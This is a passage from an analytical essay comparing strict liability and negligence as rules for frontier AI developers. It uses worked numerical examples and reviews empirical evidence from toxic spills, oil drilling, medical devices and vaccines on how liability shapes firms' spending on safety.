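Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, and z is how much the victim does whatever exposes them to it. The probability p depends on how careful both are, L is the size of the loss, and r is what the manufacturer spends on research. A manufacturer that has to pay this loss will choose r to make the sum of research and expected damages as small as possible, which gives

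r = √(w × z × p × L)

If w × z × p × L is 100, with money in millions of dollars, the manufacturer spends $10 million on research and expects to pay $10 million in damages. Spending either $5 million or $20 million on research would raise the expected total of research and damages from $20 million to $25 million.

Under this rule, careful operators and victims pay nothing for accidents, so they have no reason to limit how often they expose others or themselves to the risk. The manufacturer can correct this for operators by adding the expected cost of harm to the price of each use. It cannot charge passers-by, which is why Guerra and colleagues call the result "second-best".

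One proposal is to put the remaining loss on manufacturers, because they can pass it on to buyers through higher prices, while operators cannot easily pass it back to manufacturers. To do so, buyers would have to demand safer robots, and they usually cannot see how safe a robot is. Published failure rates should make safety somewhat easier to judge for AI models. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to keep records that could prove an operator careless. Those records would help courts, but they would also help a developer blame a doctor for missing one warning among hundreds.

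The results depend on the assumptions that a human operator has some control over the robot and that courts can tell whether that person took the right amount of care. Manufacturers are also assumed to compete on price, and to be able to measure use and reduce accidents by spending more on research. For a fully automated robot, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

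Frontier developers can measure use, since they already charge many customers by the amount of text a model processes. But the amount of text is a poor measure of danger, because a single command to a hospital's computer can do more harm than a million words of poetry. Frontier developers are also few, so competition may not work as the theory requires. And a developer cannot choose the best value of r for a danger it does not know about.

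Guerra and colleagues also treat everyone who makes the robot as a single manufacturer, and leave the division of liability within that group for later work. In *Liability or no liability?*, Parisi considers extending the rule to other third parties. For AI, the dispute is often over how to divide liability among the makers. In the clinic example, the software company operates the developer's model but also makes the product that the clinic uses.

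Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, the developer's liability depends on what downstream firms and users could have foreseen. A deployer that had seen its agent dismiss alerts before could not shift liability to the developer under such a rule. If neither the deployer nor the clinic had any warning, and the dismissal counted as a tort, the patient could recover from the developer. Weil has also worked on similar legislation in New York, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

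## What each rule would lead a frontier developer to spend on safety

A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so the choice of liability rule affects how much harm happens as well as who pays for it. Economists usually study this effect with a simple model, which Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). The basic version assumes that a firm knows its risks and can pay for any harm it causes. A frontier developer may not meet either condition, which would change how strict liability compares with negligence.

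### Care and activity

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm the accident would do. Spending more makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care, x*, makes the total of care and expected harm as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

In the earlier example, the developer's test carries a 5% chance of a $10 million break-in, which $200,000 of monitoring reduces to 1%. Precautions and expected harm together cost $500,000 if the developer does nothing, $300,000 with monitoring, and $500,000 if it also rebuilds its network. The total is lowest with monitoring alone, so x* is $200,000.

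Under strict liability the developer pays for its precautions and for any break-in, so its expected costs are the same three totals, and it chooses monitoring. Under negligence, if courts correctly require monitoring, a developer that monitors pays only the $200,000. A developer that does nothing is liable for any break-in and expects to pay $500,000, so negligence also gives developers good reason to monitor. The economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that the two rules lead to the same level of care.

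They differ in how many tests the developer runs. If b(z) is its benefit from running z tests, society gains most when z maximises

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

In the example, another test is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds $300,000. Under strict liability, each test costs the developer $300,000 including expected damages, so it runs only worthwhile tests. Under negligence, each test costs it only $200,000, so it will also run a test worth $250,000, which leaves the developer and outsiders together $50,000 worse off. This is the activity-level argument from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The excess is largest for activities that stay dangerous despite care, because they leave the most harm for outsiders to bear.

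When a firm sells a service under strict liability, the price of each use has to cover the harm the firm expects that use to cause. Under negligence, the price covers only the cost of care, so customers use a risky service more than they should.

Negligence can restrain activity if courts sometimes treat releasing a model as careless in itself, as Ramakrishnan argues they can. Strict liability can restrain activity too much if outsiders receive many of the benefits. But courts applying negligence law can judge only the precautions they can observe. They can check whether the monitoring software was running, but they can hardly check how closely an engineer read its alerts. A strictly liable firm has a reason to make sure its engineers read the alerts closely, even if no court could ever examine whether they did.

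### A disaster bigger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it has. If its assets, y, are smaller than the harm, a strictly liable firm minimises

x + p(x)y

and takes too little care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of destroying $1 trillion of property, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of destroying $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so it takes the extra profit.

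A firm that meets the negligence standard keeps all its assets even if a disaster happens. Shavell shows that this can be enough to make the firm take the right level of care, as long as its assets are not too far below the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore counts the risk of catastrophe as a reason to prefer negligence, but Weil and Porcaro want strict liability for the most dangerous models.

He illustrates the point with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that might do $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes. The costs and risks below are his, and the last two columns follow from them.

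| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. It has only $5 billion to lose, so moving from basic to advanced would save it $25 million in expected damages but cost an extra $40 million.

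Under negligence, the developer's spending on safety depends on which regime courts require. If they require the advanced regime, the developer complies, because complying costs $50 million and staying with the basic regime costs $60 million, including expected damages. If they require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer stays with the basic regime and accepts that it will lose everything if the disaster happens.

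Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. Even complete immunity would not make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for a firm this small, because it would still cost $200 million, more than three times the cost of the basic regime with full liability.

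Under strict liability, a richer developer has reason to spend more on safety. The advanced regime costs $40 million more than the basic one and reduces risk by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself once the developer's assets exceed $8 billion. The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and reduces risk by a further 0.4 points, so it pays for itself only if assets exceed $37.5 billion. Insurance would have the same effect as assets if the insurer could see which regime the developer had chosen and set the premium accordingly.

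If courts require the comprehensive regime under negligence, a developer adopts it once its assets exceed $30 billion. The threshold is lower because complying removes the whole 0.5% chance of liability the developer would face with the advanced regime, rather than 0.4 percentage points of it.

So negligence has a small advantage near insolvency. It produces more care than strict liability for developers with between $4 billion and $8 billion if courts require the advanced regime, and for those with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion if courts require the comprehensive one. A developer that complies avoids the liability that would have remained under the required regime. Safer regimes leave less liability to avoid, so negligence adds the least incentive to take the precautions that remove most of the danger.

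These sums simplify a good deal by treating the disaster as all or nothing and each regime's price as its full cost, not an addition to the cost of the cheaper one. They also assume that the developer cares only about average costs and that courts always trace the harm and judge the developer's care correctly. They leave out the effect of safety spending on the money available to victims, but including it changes each total by less than $1 million. A more serious omission is that managers may fear for their careers or for other people's lives, which would push them towards the safer regimes under either rule.

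Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a firm's chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following best practice will offer some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, so businesspeople and programmers will make more of the decisions. That seems right for a firm without insurance. But if the firm needs insurance, an underwriter who can refuse to cover a badly tested model may be more persuasive than the firm's own lawyer.

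### Whether frontier developers could pay

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion to lose. In October 2025 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A company worth that much would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, and would also choose it under negligence if courts required it.

A strictly liable developer worth $500 billion would still take too little care against a larger disaster. Suppose the possible harm is $10 trillion, and a fourth safety regime costing $2 billion would lower its chance from 0.1% under the comprehensive regime to 0.01%. The fourth regime costs $1.8 billion more than the comprehensive one and prevents $9 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would save the developer only $450 million in expected losses. The developer would have to be worth about $2 trillion before the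 fourth regime was worth buying, or $1.8 trillion if negligence law required it. The difference between the two rules is again small compared with the problem they share, which is that a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Weil's extra punitive damages for smaller accidents are meant to address that problem.

A developer's market value is also a better measure of what its owners might lose than of what victims could collect. Much of that value comes from profits investors expect in later years, which a disaster could wipe out within days. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are usually paid before people with tort claims.

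Developers can pay for ordinary accidents. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, which is more than almost any injury case would cost. Insurance adds much less. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put it much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the $37.5 billion that a strictly liable developer would need in assets or insurance before it chose the comprehensive regime.

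Some developers belong to much richer groups. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. But a parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a group could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money. Shavell suggests making a second party liable if it has some control over the party that cannot pay, which here could mean the parent.

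Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks. A minimum-asset rule keeps out small firms even when their work would do more good than harm. Voluntary insurance does little, because a firm with limited assets has no reason to buy much. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover pays to insure $90,000 that they could never lose. Compulsory insurance leads a firm to take proper care only if the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can't, the firm pays the same premium however careless it is, and may take even less care than it would without insurance.

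*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) concludes from the judgment-proof problem that lawmakers should rely on safety regulation in advance. The argument is strong for the largest disasters but weaker for harm that a developer could pay for many times over. A cap on liability would recreate the problem even for rich developers. Under a $15 billion cap, like the American nuclear industry's, a strictly liable developer would stop at the advanced regime however much money it had.

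### Looking for dangers nobody has found

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows its risks. *Liability for Unknown Risks* (2016) separates risks that a firm doesn't know about from risks that are unknown even to the best science of the time. A frontier developer can address the first kind by running more tests.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed. If it does, the expected harm is $500 million. Fixing it would cost $80 million and lower the expected harm to $100 million. A $10 million test would show whether the model has the tendency. Without the test, the developer will not make the fix, because $80 million is too much to spend on a problem that probably does not exist.

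| | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $50 million | $28 million |
| To the developer under strict liability | $50 million | $28 million |
| To the developer under negligence, if courts consider only what it knew | $0 | $18 million |
| To the developer under negligence, if courts consider what the test would have shown | $50 million | $18 million |

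Under strict liability, the developer faces the same costs as society, so it runs the test and would pay up to $32 million for it, which is what the test is worth. If courts excuse the developer for any risk it did not know about, it pays nothing for harm from those risks, so it does not run the test.

If courts judge the developer as if it knew what the test would have shown, it runs the test, and may even spend too much on it. A developer that tests and makes the fix pays nothing for the harm that the fix fails to prevent, so it would spend up to $42 million on a test worth $32 million. A court could avoid this by asking whether the test was worth its cost, but it would need all the figures in the example.

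Two articles from 1992 reached these conclusions in general form. Both found that strict liability leads to the right amount of research, according to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that negligence leads to too much research. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considered several versions of negligence and found that the result depends on the details of the rule. American courts usually ask what the defendant should have known, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the one above it. However, if a victim cannot show what a search would have found, the developer may be in much the same position as if courts excused ignorance.

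Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that insurance can remove the incentive to test for danger, even under strict liability. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can buy cover at a premium based on the average risk. If it tests the model and finds a dangerous tendency, it may face a much higher premium, so a cautious firm may prefer not to know. In their economic model, this can happen even when the information is free. An insurer could reduce the problem by refusing to cover a model until the developer has run certain tests, but it would have to identify the right ones.

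A developer cannot budget tests for a danger that nobody has imagined. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024) studies how negligence and strict liability work when people are unaware of some possible harms. Every other firm learns of such a harm from the first lawsuit over it. Negligence then has an advantage because the court must also decide how much care the danger calls for, whereas under strict liability other firms must work that out for themselves. But many cases end in a settlement or an unexplained jury verdict, from which other developers learn that a danger exists but little about what to do.

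### Test records as evidence

A developer that looks for dangers also creates evidence. Its records may help persuade a court that it was careful, but they may also help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, or that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that this has long been a problem in litigation over toxic substances. He thinks AI developers have more to gain from ignorance than makers of cars and chemicals, because they face no comparable regime of regulators who can order tests or recalls.

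Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, even though a victim would not need to prove what the developer knew. Evidence of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and evidence of causation would become more costly to the developer because it could lead directly to liability.

The test example supports Ramakrishnan on causation. Suppose victims have trouble proving their cases without the developer's records, and so recover only 30% of what they are owed if it never ran the test. Not testing then costs the developer an expected $15 million, compared with $18 million for testing under negligence and $28 million under strict liability, so it does not test under either rule. It would test only if victims without records recovered at least 36% of their losses under negligence, or at least 56% under strict liability. The threshold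 is higher under strict liability because a developer that tests and fixes its model still has to pay for the harm that remains, and its own records help victims prove their claims.

The same incentive affects how a developer releases a model. If a criminal uses a hosted model to attack a company, the developer's logs may contain evidence of it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the victim may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing is riskier in this case but less likely to lead to a successful claim. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence a developer must at least consider that a court may call the decision to publish careless. Strict liability removes that concern because the developer's reasons for publishing do not matter.

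Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an accident victim generally cannot use a firm's later repair to prove that the firm was negligent or its product defective. A developer can therefore retrain a model without seeming to admit fault. But courts often admit the investigation that led to the repair, so a search like Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts could produce evidence against the company that ran it. Anthropic searched and published the results anyway, so legal self-interest does not explain everything developers do. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming that AI companies act only from legal self-interest, or that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

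Courts could also hold missing records against a developer. The European presumption against a developer that withholds evidence is a strong reason not to hide test results, but it may not help if the developer never ran the test. The stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine goes further because it makes the developer prove that it took care, which requires records.

*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) examines how to make firms investigate a product's risks before launch when they cannot pay for all the damage it might do. In the model, a legislature can base payments on the evidence the firm had gathered by the time the damage occurred, and this achieves anything that a liability scheme could. The legislature gains nothing by also asking the firm at the start how risky it thinks its product is. For AI, this could mean charging a developer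 less if it had tested thoroughly and found little, and more if it had barely tested. A court would need some way to tell a thorough test from one the developer had designed to find nothing.

### Research and the development-risk defence

The European development-risk defence depends on the best accessible knowledge, so a developer cannot benefit from its own ignorance. To use the defence, it has to follow the published research and run the tests others have invented.

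The defence gives a developer much less reason to invent new tests. Suppose no existing test could reveal the tendency in the example, and it would cost $20 million to develop one that could. Society should want the research, since it would lower the total cost from $50 million to $38 million. A strictly liable developer would pay for it. A developer with the defence would expect to pay nothing if it did no research, but $38 million if it developed the test, because it would then lose the defence.

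Publishing the method would also weaken every other developer's defence, which would help victims, but the inventor would gain little from that. Strict liability does not fully solve this problem either. Weil acknowledges that safety research is partly a public good, because developers who did not pay for it can still use the results, and suggests prizes, subsidies and government research to make up the shortfall in research.

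Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, makes a case for the opposite view, considering harm that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered it. If the seller is strictly liable to those customers for ordinary compensation, it has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Courts could correct these incentives with punitive damages tailored to each situation, but Lee finds that immunity for the unknowable harm can do so more simply.

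The argument depends on the harm being unknowable. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release suggest that developers can find many dangerous tendencies of AI models in advance. A court would have to distinguish unknowable harm from harm that a developer had merely failed to find, and developers would always claim that the harm was unknowable. The victims Lee considers are also customers, whereas a frontier model can hurt people who never chose to use it.

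### When courts make mistakes

The basic model assumes that courts set the right standard and recognise when a firm has met it. Shavell shows that a firm unsure how a court will judge its precautions will often take more care than it should, because a little extra care may cost less than the risk of narrowly missing the standard and paying for all the harm. For an AI developer, this could mean another month of tests or a model that refuses harmless questions.

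A developer close to insolvency may do the opposite. The developer with $5 billion adopted the advanced regime because it expected complete protection. That protection is worth less if there is a real chance that a court will call the advanced regime careless anyway. The developer then returns to the basic regime unless it thinks the court is more than 60% likely to find it not negligent. An unpredictable standard could therefore remove the advantage that Ramakrishnan sees in negligence.

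Courts may also set the standard predictably too low, perhaps because they rely on what other developers do. A developer with $100 billion would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability. If courts required only the advanced regime under negligence, the developer would adopt that one instead, and the total of safety costs and expected harm would be $650 million higher. If the standard is far too high, Shavell finds that a firm may ignore it and choose the level of care it would have chosen under strict liability.

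Strict liability avoids errors in judging care, but under either rule developers may spend too little on safety if courts undervalue the harm. Suppose most of the loss in the $10 million break-in is purely economic, so the victim can recover only $3 million. Monitoring would then reduce a strictly liable developer's expected damages by $120,000 but cost $200,000, so the developer would not monitor. It would not monitor under negligence either, because its expected damages without monitoring would be only $150,000. Monitoring would be worthwhile only if damages exceeded $5 million under strict liability or $4 million under negligence. In this example, letting victims recover more of their losses would improve safety more than replacing one rule with the other.

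### Competition between developers

Safety work also takes time, and a developer that delays a launch may lose customers to a rival. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o for this reason. In a later complaint, which Ramakrishnan cites, another plaintiff alleges that Microsoft approved the launch through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had shortened the tests. No court has decided whether either allegation is true.

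In the model, a developer's cost of care includes the profit it loses by waiting. Suppose the comprehensive regime delays a launch by two months, and being first is worth $300 million. The regime then costs the developer $500 million instead of $200 million. The developer would need $112.5 billion in assets to choose the regime under strict liability, three times as much as before, and $90 billion under negligence. Society loses much less than the developer, since most of the $300 million goes to a competitor.

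A court applying negligence would have to decide whether the lost lead counts as a burden. If it does, a developer in a close race could justify taking less care than one with no rivals. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one prevents $800 million of expected harm. A court would still require the move if the lead were worth $300 million, but not if it were worth $700 million, because the burden would then be $850 million. Courts should therefore ignore profits that only move from one developer to another, though they may have trouble separating those profits from the value customers get from having a better model sooner.

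If every developer had to take the same precautions, all of them would launch later and none would lose its lead. Either rule could help bring this about among developers that are subject to the same courts and have enough to lose. Those courts may not be able to hold a developer in another country liable. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries such as the United States and China would enforce each other's tort judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

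Tort law also cannot make one developer pay for causing another to hurry. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI responds by taking less care, and OpenAI's next system injures someone. A court is unlikely to hold Meta liable, even though its decision contributed to the injury. OpenAI would have to pay under strict liability, but under negligence only if the victim could show that it had failed to take reasonable care.

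### How the rules compare

The table assumes that courts apply each rule accurately and that outsiders receive few of the benefits.

| Rule | Care | Activity | Research into risks | Disclosure | Near insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Right level | Restrained | Strong incentive for dangers the developer suspects | Discouraged, since records help prove causation | Too little care once the harm exceeds the developer's assets |
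| Negligence | Right level | Little restraint, unless the release itself is careless | Only the research that courts expect | Mixed, since records can prove care or knowledge | Slightly more care than under strict liability, if the developer can afford the standard |
| Negligence with the burden of proof on the developer | Right level | Little restraint | Stronger, since the developer needs test results to win | Encouraged when the results are good | Much like ordinary negligence |
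| Product liability with a development-risk defence | Right level for discoverable dangers | Restrained for discoverable dangers | Strong for existing tests, weak for new ones | Courts can order it, but publishing a new test weakens the defence | Much like strict liability |
| Strict liability with a cap | Too low for disasters above the cap | Too much where such disasters are possible | Weak for disasters above the cap | Discouraged, as under strict liability | A rich developer behaves as if it had only the capped amount |

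## Evidence on whether liability changes what firms spend on safety

Frontier developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so economists cannot easily measure how liability affects it. They have better evidence from chemical plants, oil wells and medical devices, because the rules in those industries changed on a known date or differed between states. Most firms in those industries knew roughly what could go wrong, so the results apply best to dangers AI developers already know about.

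### Toxic spills and dog bites

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) is the closest thing to a direct test of strict liability against negligence. Most American states have their own laws on who pays to clean up toxic sites that are not serious enough for the federal programme. These laws made polluters strictly liable in 27 states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995, while the rest required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state from 1987 to 1995, an average of about 13 per state per year.

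States with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so simple comparisons can make the law look harmful. States that had it suffered more than twice as many injuries as similar states that didn't, and still about 40% more after an adjustment for permanent differences between states. To account for which states adopted the law, Alberini and Austin estimated each state's chance of adopting it from its past spills, industry and politics, and used that estimate in place of the actual law. Strict liability then appeared to cut injuries by about half. Among states that already had it, injuries fell much more slowly, by about 10% in five years.

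The result is not very secure, because it changes direction with the method. A state may pass a tough law after an unusually bad year, and the following years would probably be better even without the law. The state laws also made polluters pay for clean-up rather than for injuries, and federal law already imposed strict liability at the worst sites in every state.

The findings on firm size are just as relevant to AI. In states with strict liability, injuries rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees, while in negligence states they rose with the number of larger plants. Alberini and Austin suspected that large firms were handing dangerous work to small ones that could not pay for an accident. They cite Allied Chemical, which in 1973 passed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone later turned up in a river and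 throughout the plant. The small company was worth $32 by the time regulators fined it $3.8 million.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), the published version of the study, again found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of spills, and that small firms accounted for more of the spills where it applied. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so they may have specialised in riskier work without large firms having created them for that purpose. Frontier developers cannot easily hand the training of a large model to a company worth $32. They could more easily let a small firm run an older model for customers whose work they consider too risky.

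Dog-bite law might offer another comparison, since *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 states with strict liability. But research on bites has tended to compare places with and without breed bans. Those bans affect which dogs people own, so the research provides little evidence on whether owners who expect to pay for bites take more precautions, such as building a better fence.

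### Parent companies and small drillers

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. The parent now pays only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. Some appeals courts already followed a similarly narrow rule, while others had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to.

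*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference as a natural experiment, with data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. It compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground.

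These plants cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%, but their output and employment did not measurably change. In the economic model's terms, they took less care and kept their activity level the same. One explanation is that pollution controls are often a fixed cost, which a plant pays however much it produces. Testing a model before release is also largely a fixed cost, so weaker liability might likewise reduce testing without changing how widely the developer sells the model.

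The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances and in groups close to financial distress. It also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with share price volatility, as pay in stock options tends to. Frontier developers that pay their managers in a similar way may have the same problem even if they are far from bankruptcy.

The study is limited as evidence about accidents because plants report their own emissions, nearly 85% of the records show no waste going into the ground, and much of the waste that did was disposed of lawfully. But it supports the concern that rich AI companies might use poor subsidiaries for risky work.

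In June 2001, Texas passed a law to deal with oil and gas producers that cannot pay for environmental costs. It required every producer to buy a bond or similar cover for those costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies the law's effects. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule first applied to them.

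Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Before the rule, firms that went out of business abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month, compared with about three afterwards.

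Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) by about 69%. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts was 51%. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so only the violation figures can show which firms became safer. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small drillers' violations dropped while large drillers' hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from the worst small firms leaving and larger ones taking over their production.

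Four-fifths of Texas producers had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, so a rule that changed their behaviour might not change that of a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a developer facing a $10 trillion disaster is in much the same position as a driller who can't afford to plug a well. The Texas result therefore supports compulsory insurance for the largest risks, provided that insurers can judge them. Insurers had decades of experience with Texas wells, and plugging costs roughly the same from one well to the next, but they have no similar experience with a newly released model.

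Firms can also avoid liability by selling the assets that create it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil companies often sell low-revenue wells to companies with less revenue. The wells produce about as much as they would have otherwise, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The data come from regulators in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). A developer that could shed its liability by licensing an ageing model to a small host would be tempted to do the same.

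### New products

In 1993 W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested the common warning that strict liability will stop firms from developing useful things. They compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. At the average level of liability costs, research spending as a share of sales was about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. At very high levels the effect reversed. A firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to design safer products, unless liability costs are so high that it would do better to abandon them.

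The comparison across firms cannot fully separate cause from effect, because developing many new products may itself raise what a company pays for insurance. But Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found a similar effect with a different method. When American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less use for technology that prevents injuries.

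Medical implants are the main exception. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits, and a growing number of large firms stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines American medical-device patents filed between 1985 and 1995, excluding those for jaw and breast implants. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to non-implant devices.

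Foreign implant makers, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, cut back less than American ones, which suggests that the shortage of materials mattered more than patients' fear of implants. DuPont's innovation in polymers did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 the US Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

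Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many firms that build on a large supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. A frontier developer that had to pay for every accident in its customers' hospitals could refuse to sell to medical customers. If most of its income came from office software, this would reduce its revenue only slightly, but the small firms building medical tools would lose their main supplier.

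This is good evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry about useful functions disappearing, but not for copying the 1998 exemption. DuPont made an ordinary polymer and had told implant makers that they were responsible for testing their devices. A frontier developer is usually the firm best able to prevent the harm, and an exemption would remove its incentive to do so.

Lawsuits against the maker itself seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the firms faced 37 groups of lawsuits, with 215,483 cases in total. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, these firms introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category concerned. Introductions recovered soon after the cases ended. The firms did not introduce fewer products in other categories or file fewer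 patents overall.

Devices released after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones, and sued firms appeared to do more research on safety. Some of the difference in reported problems could reflect doctors' reporting habits, and the worst products might have improved without a lawsuit. This is still some of the best available evidence that liability makes new products safer. The timing is less encouraging for AI, because a frontier developer may release several generations of models in seven years, so a lawsuit over one model can end long after people have stopped using it. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, the model in the Raine family's case. A judgment would matter mainly if later models had inherited the same fault or if developers expected similar judgments in future.

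Very high liability can drive firms out of a market. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits in the 1980s did this to two of the three American makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping-cough vaccine. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress then set up a no-fault compensation fund for vaccine injuries in 1986.

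In 2004 the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the fund that compensates people injured by vaccines and limits lawsuits against manufacturers. Galasso and Luo report that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. But the other two policies raised demand, one by recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and the other by having Medicare pay for flu shots, so the figure does not isolate the effect of liability. Vaccines also continued to get safer while manufacturers were protected from lawsuits. In the 1990s a whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one. But regulators were still approving and monitoring vaccines, so they are a poor guide to the effects of limiting liability for AI.

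### What negligence trials reveal

These studies mostly treat liability as a financial cost, but a trial can also damage a firm's reputation by showing the public how it behaved. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence brings out more of this information than strict liability. To prove carelessness, the victim's lawyers ask for internal messages, test results and the names of people who objected. Under strict liability, those documents may be irrelevant, because the firm pays whether or not it was careful. Customers, investors and regulators then learn that an accident happened but not whether the firm deserves their trust.

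Suppose two developers each pay $5 million after their agents damage a customer's records. One had tested thoroughly and missed an obscure problem, while the other had ignored three warnings from its own staff. A strict liability judgment might not show this difference. A negligence trial probably would, and the second developer could then lose far more than $5 million in business.

A settlement before trial can keep the documents private under either rule, as it probably did in *Garcia*. Documents may also become public very late. Lawsuits exposed what DuPont's managers had known about a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, but only long after the managers had decided to keep using it. Luigi Zingales and Shapira concluded from those records in 2017 that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, despite the threat of liability and a damaged reputation.

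Strict liability would not hide everything, either, since victims seeking punitive damages would still look for evidence of bad conduct.

Studies suggest that how much a firm's reputation suffers depends on whom it harms. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that when American regulators caught companies falsifying their accounts, the loss from damaged reputations was more than seven times all the legal penalties combined. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and others found that companies lost about as much in share value as the legal penalties cost them, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Investors avoid a firm that has lied to investors, but its customers may not care much about pollution that harms other people.

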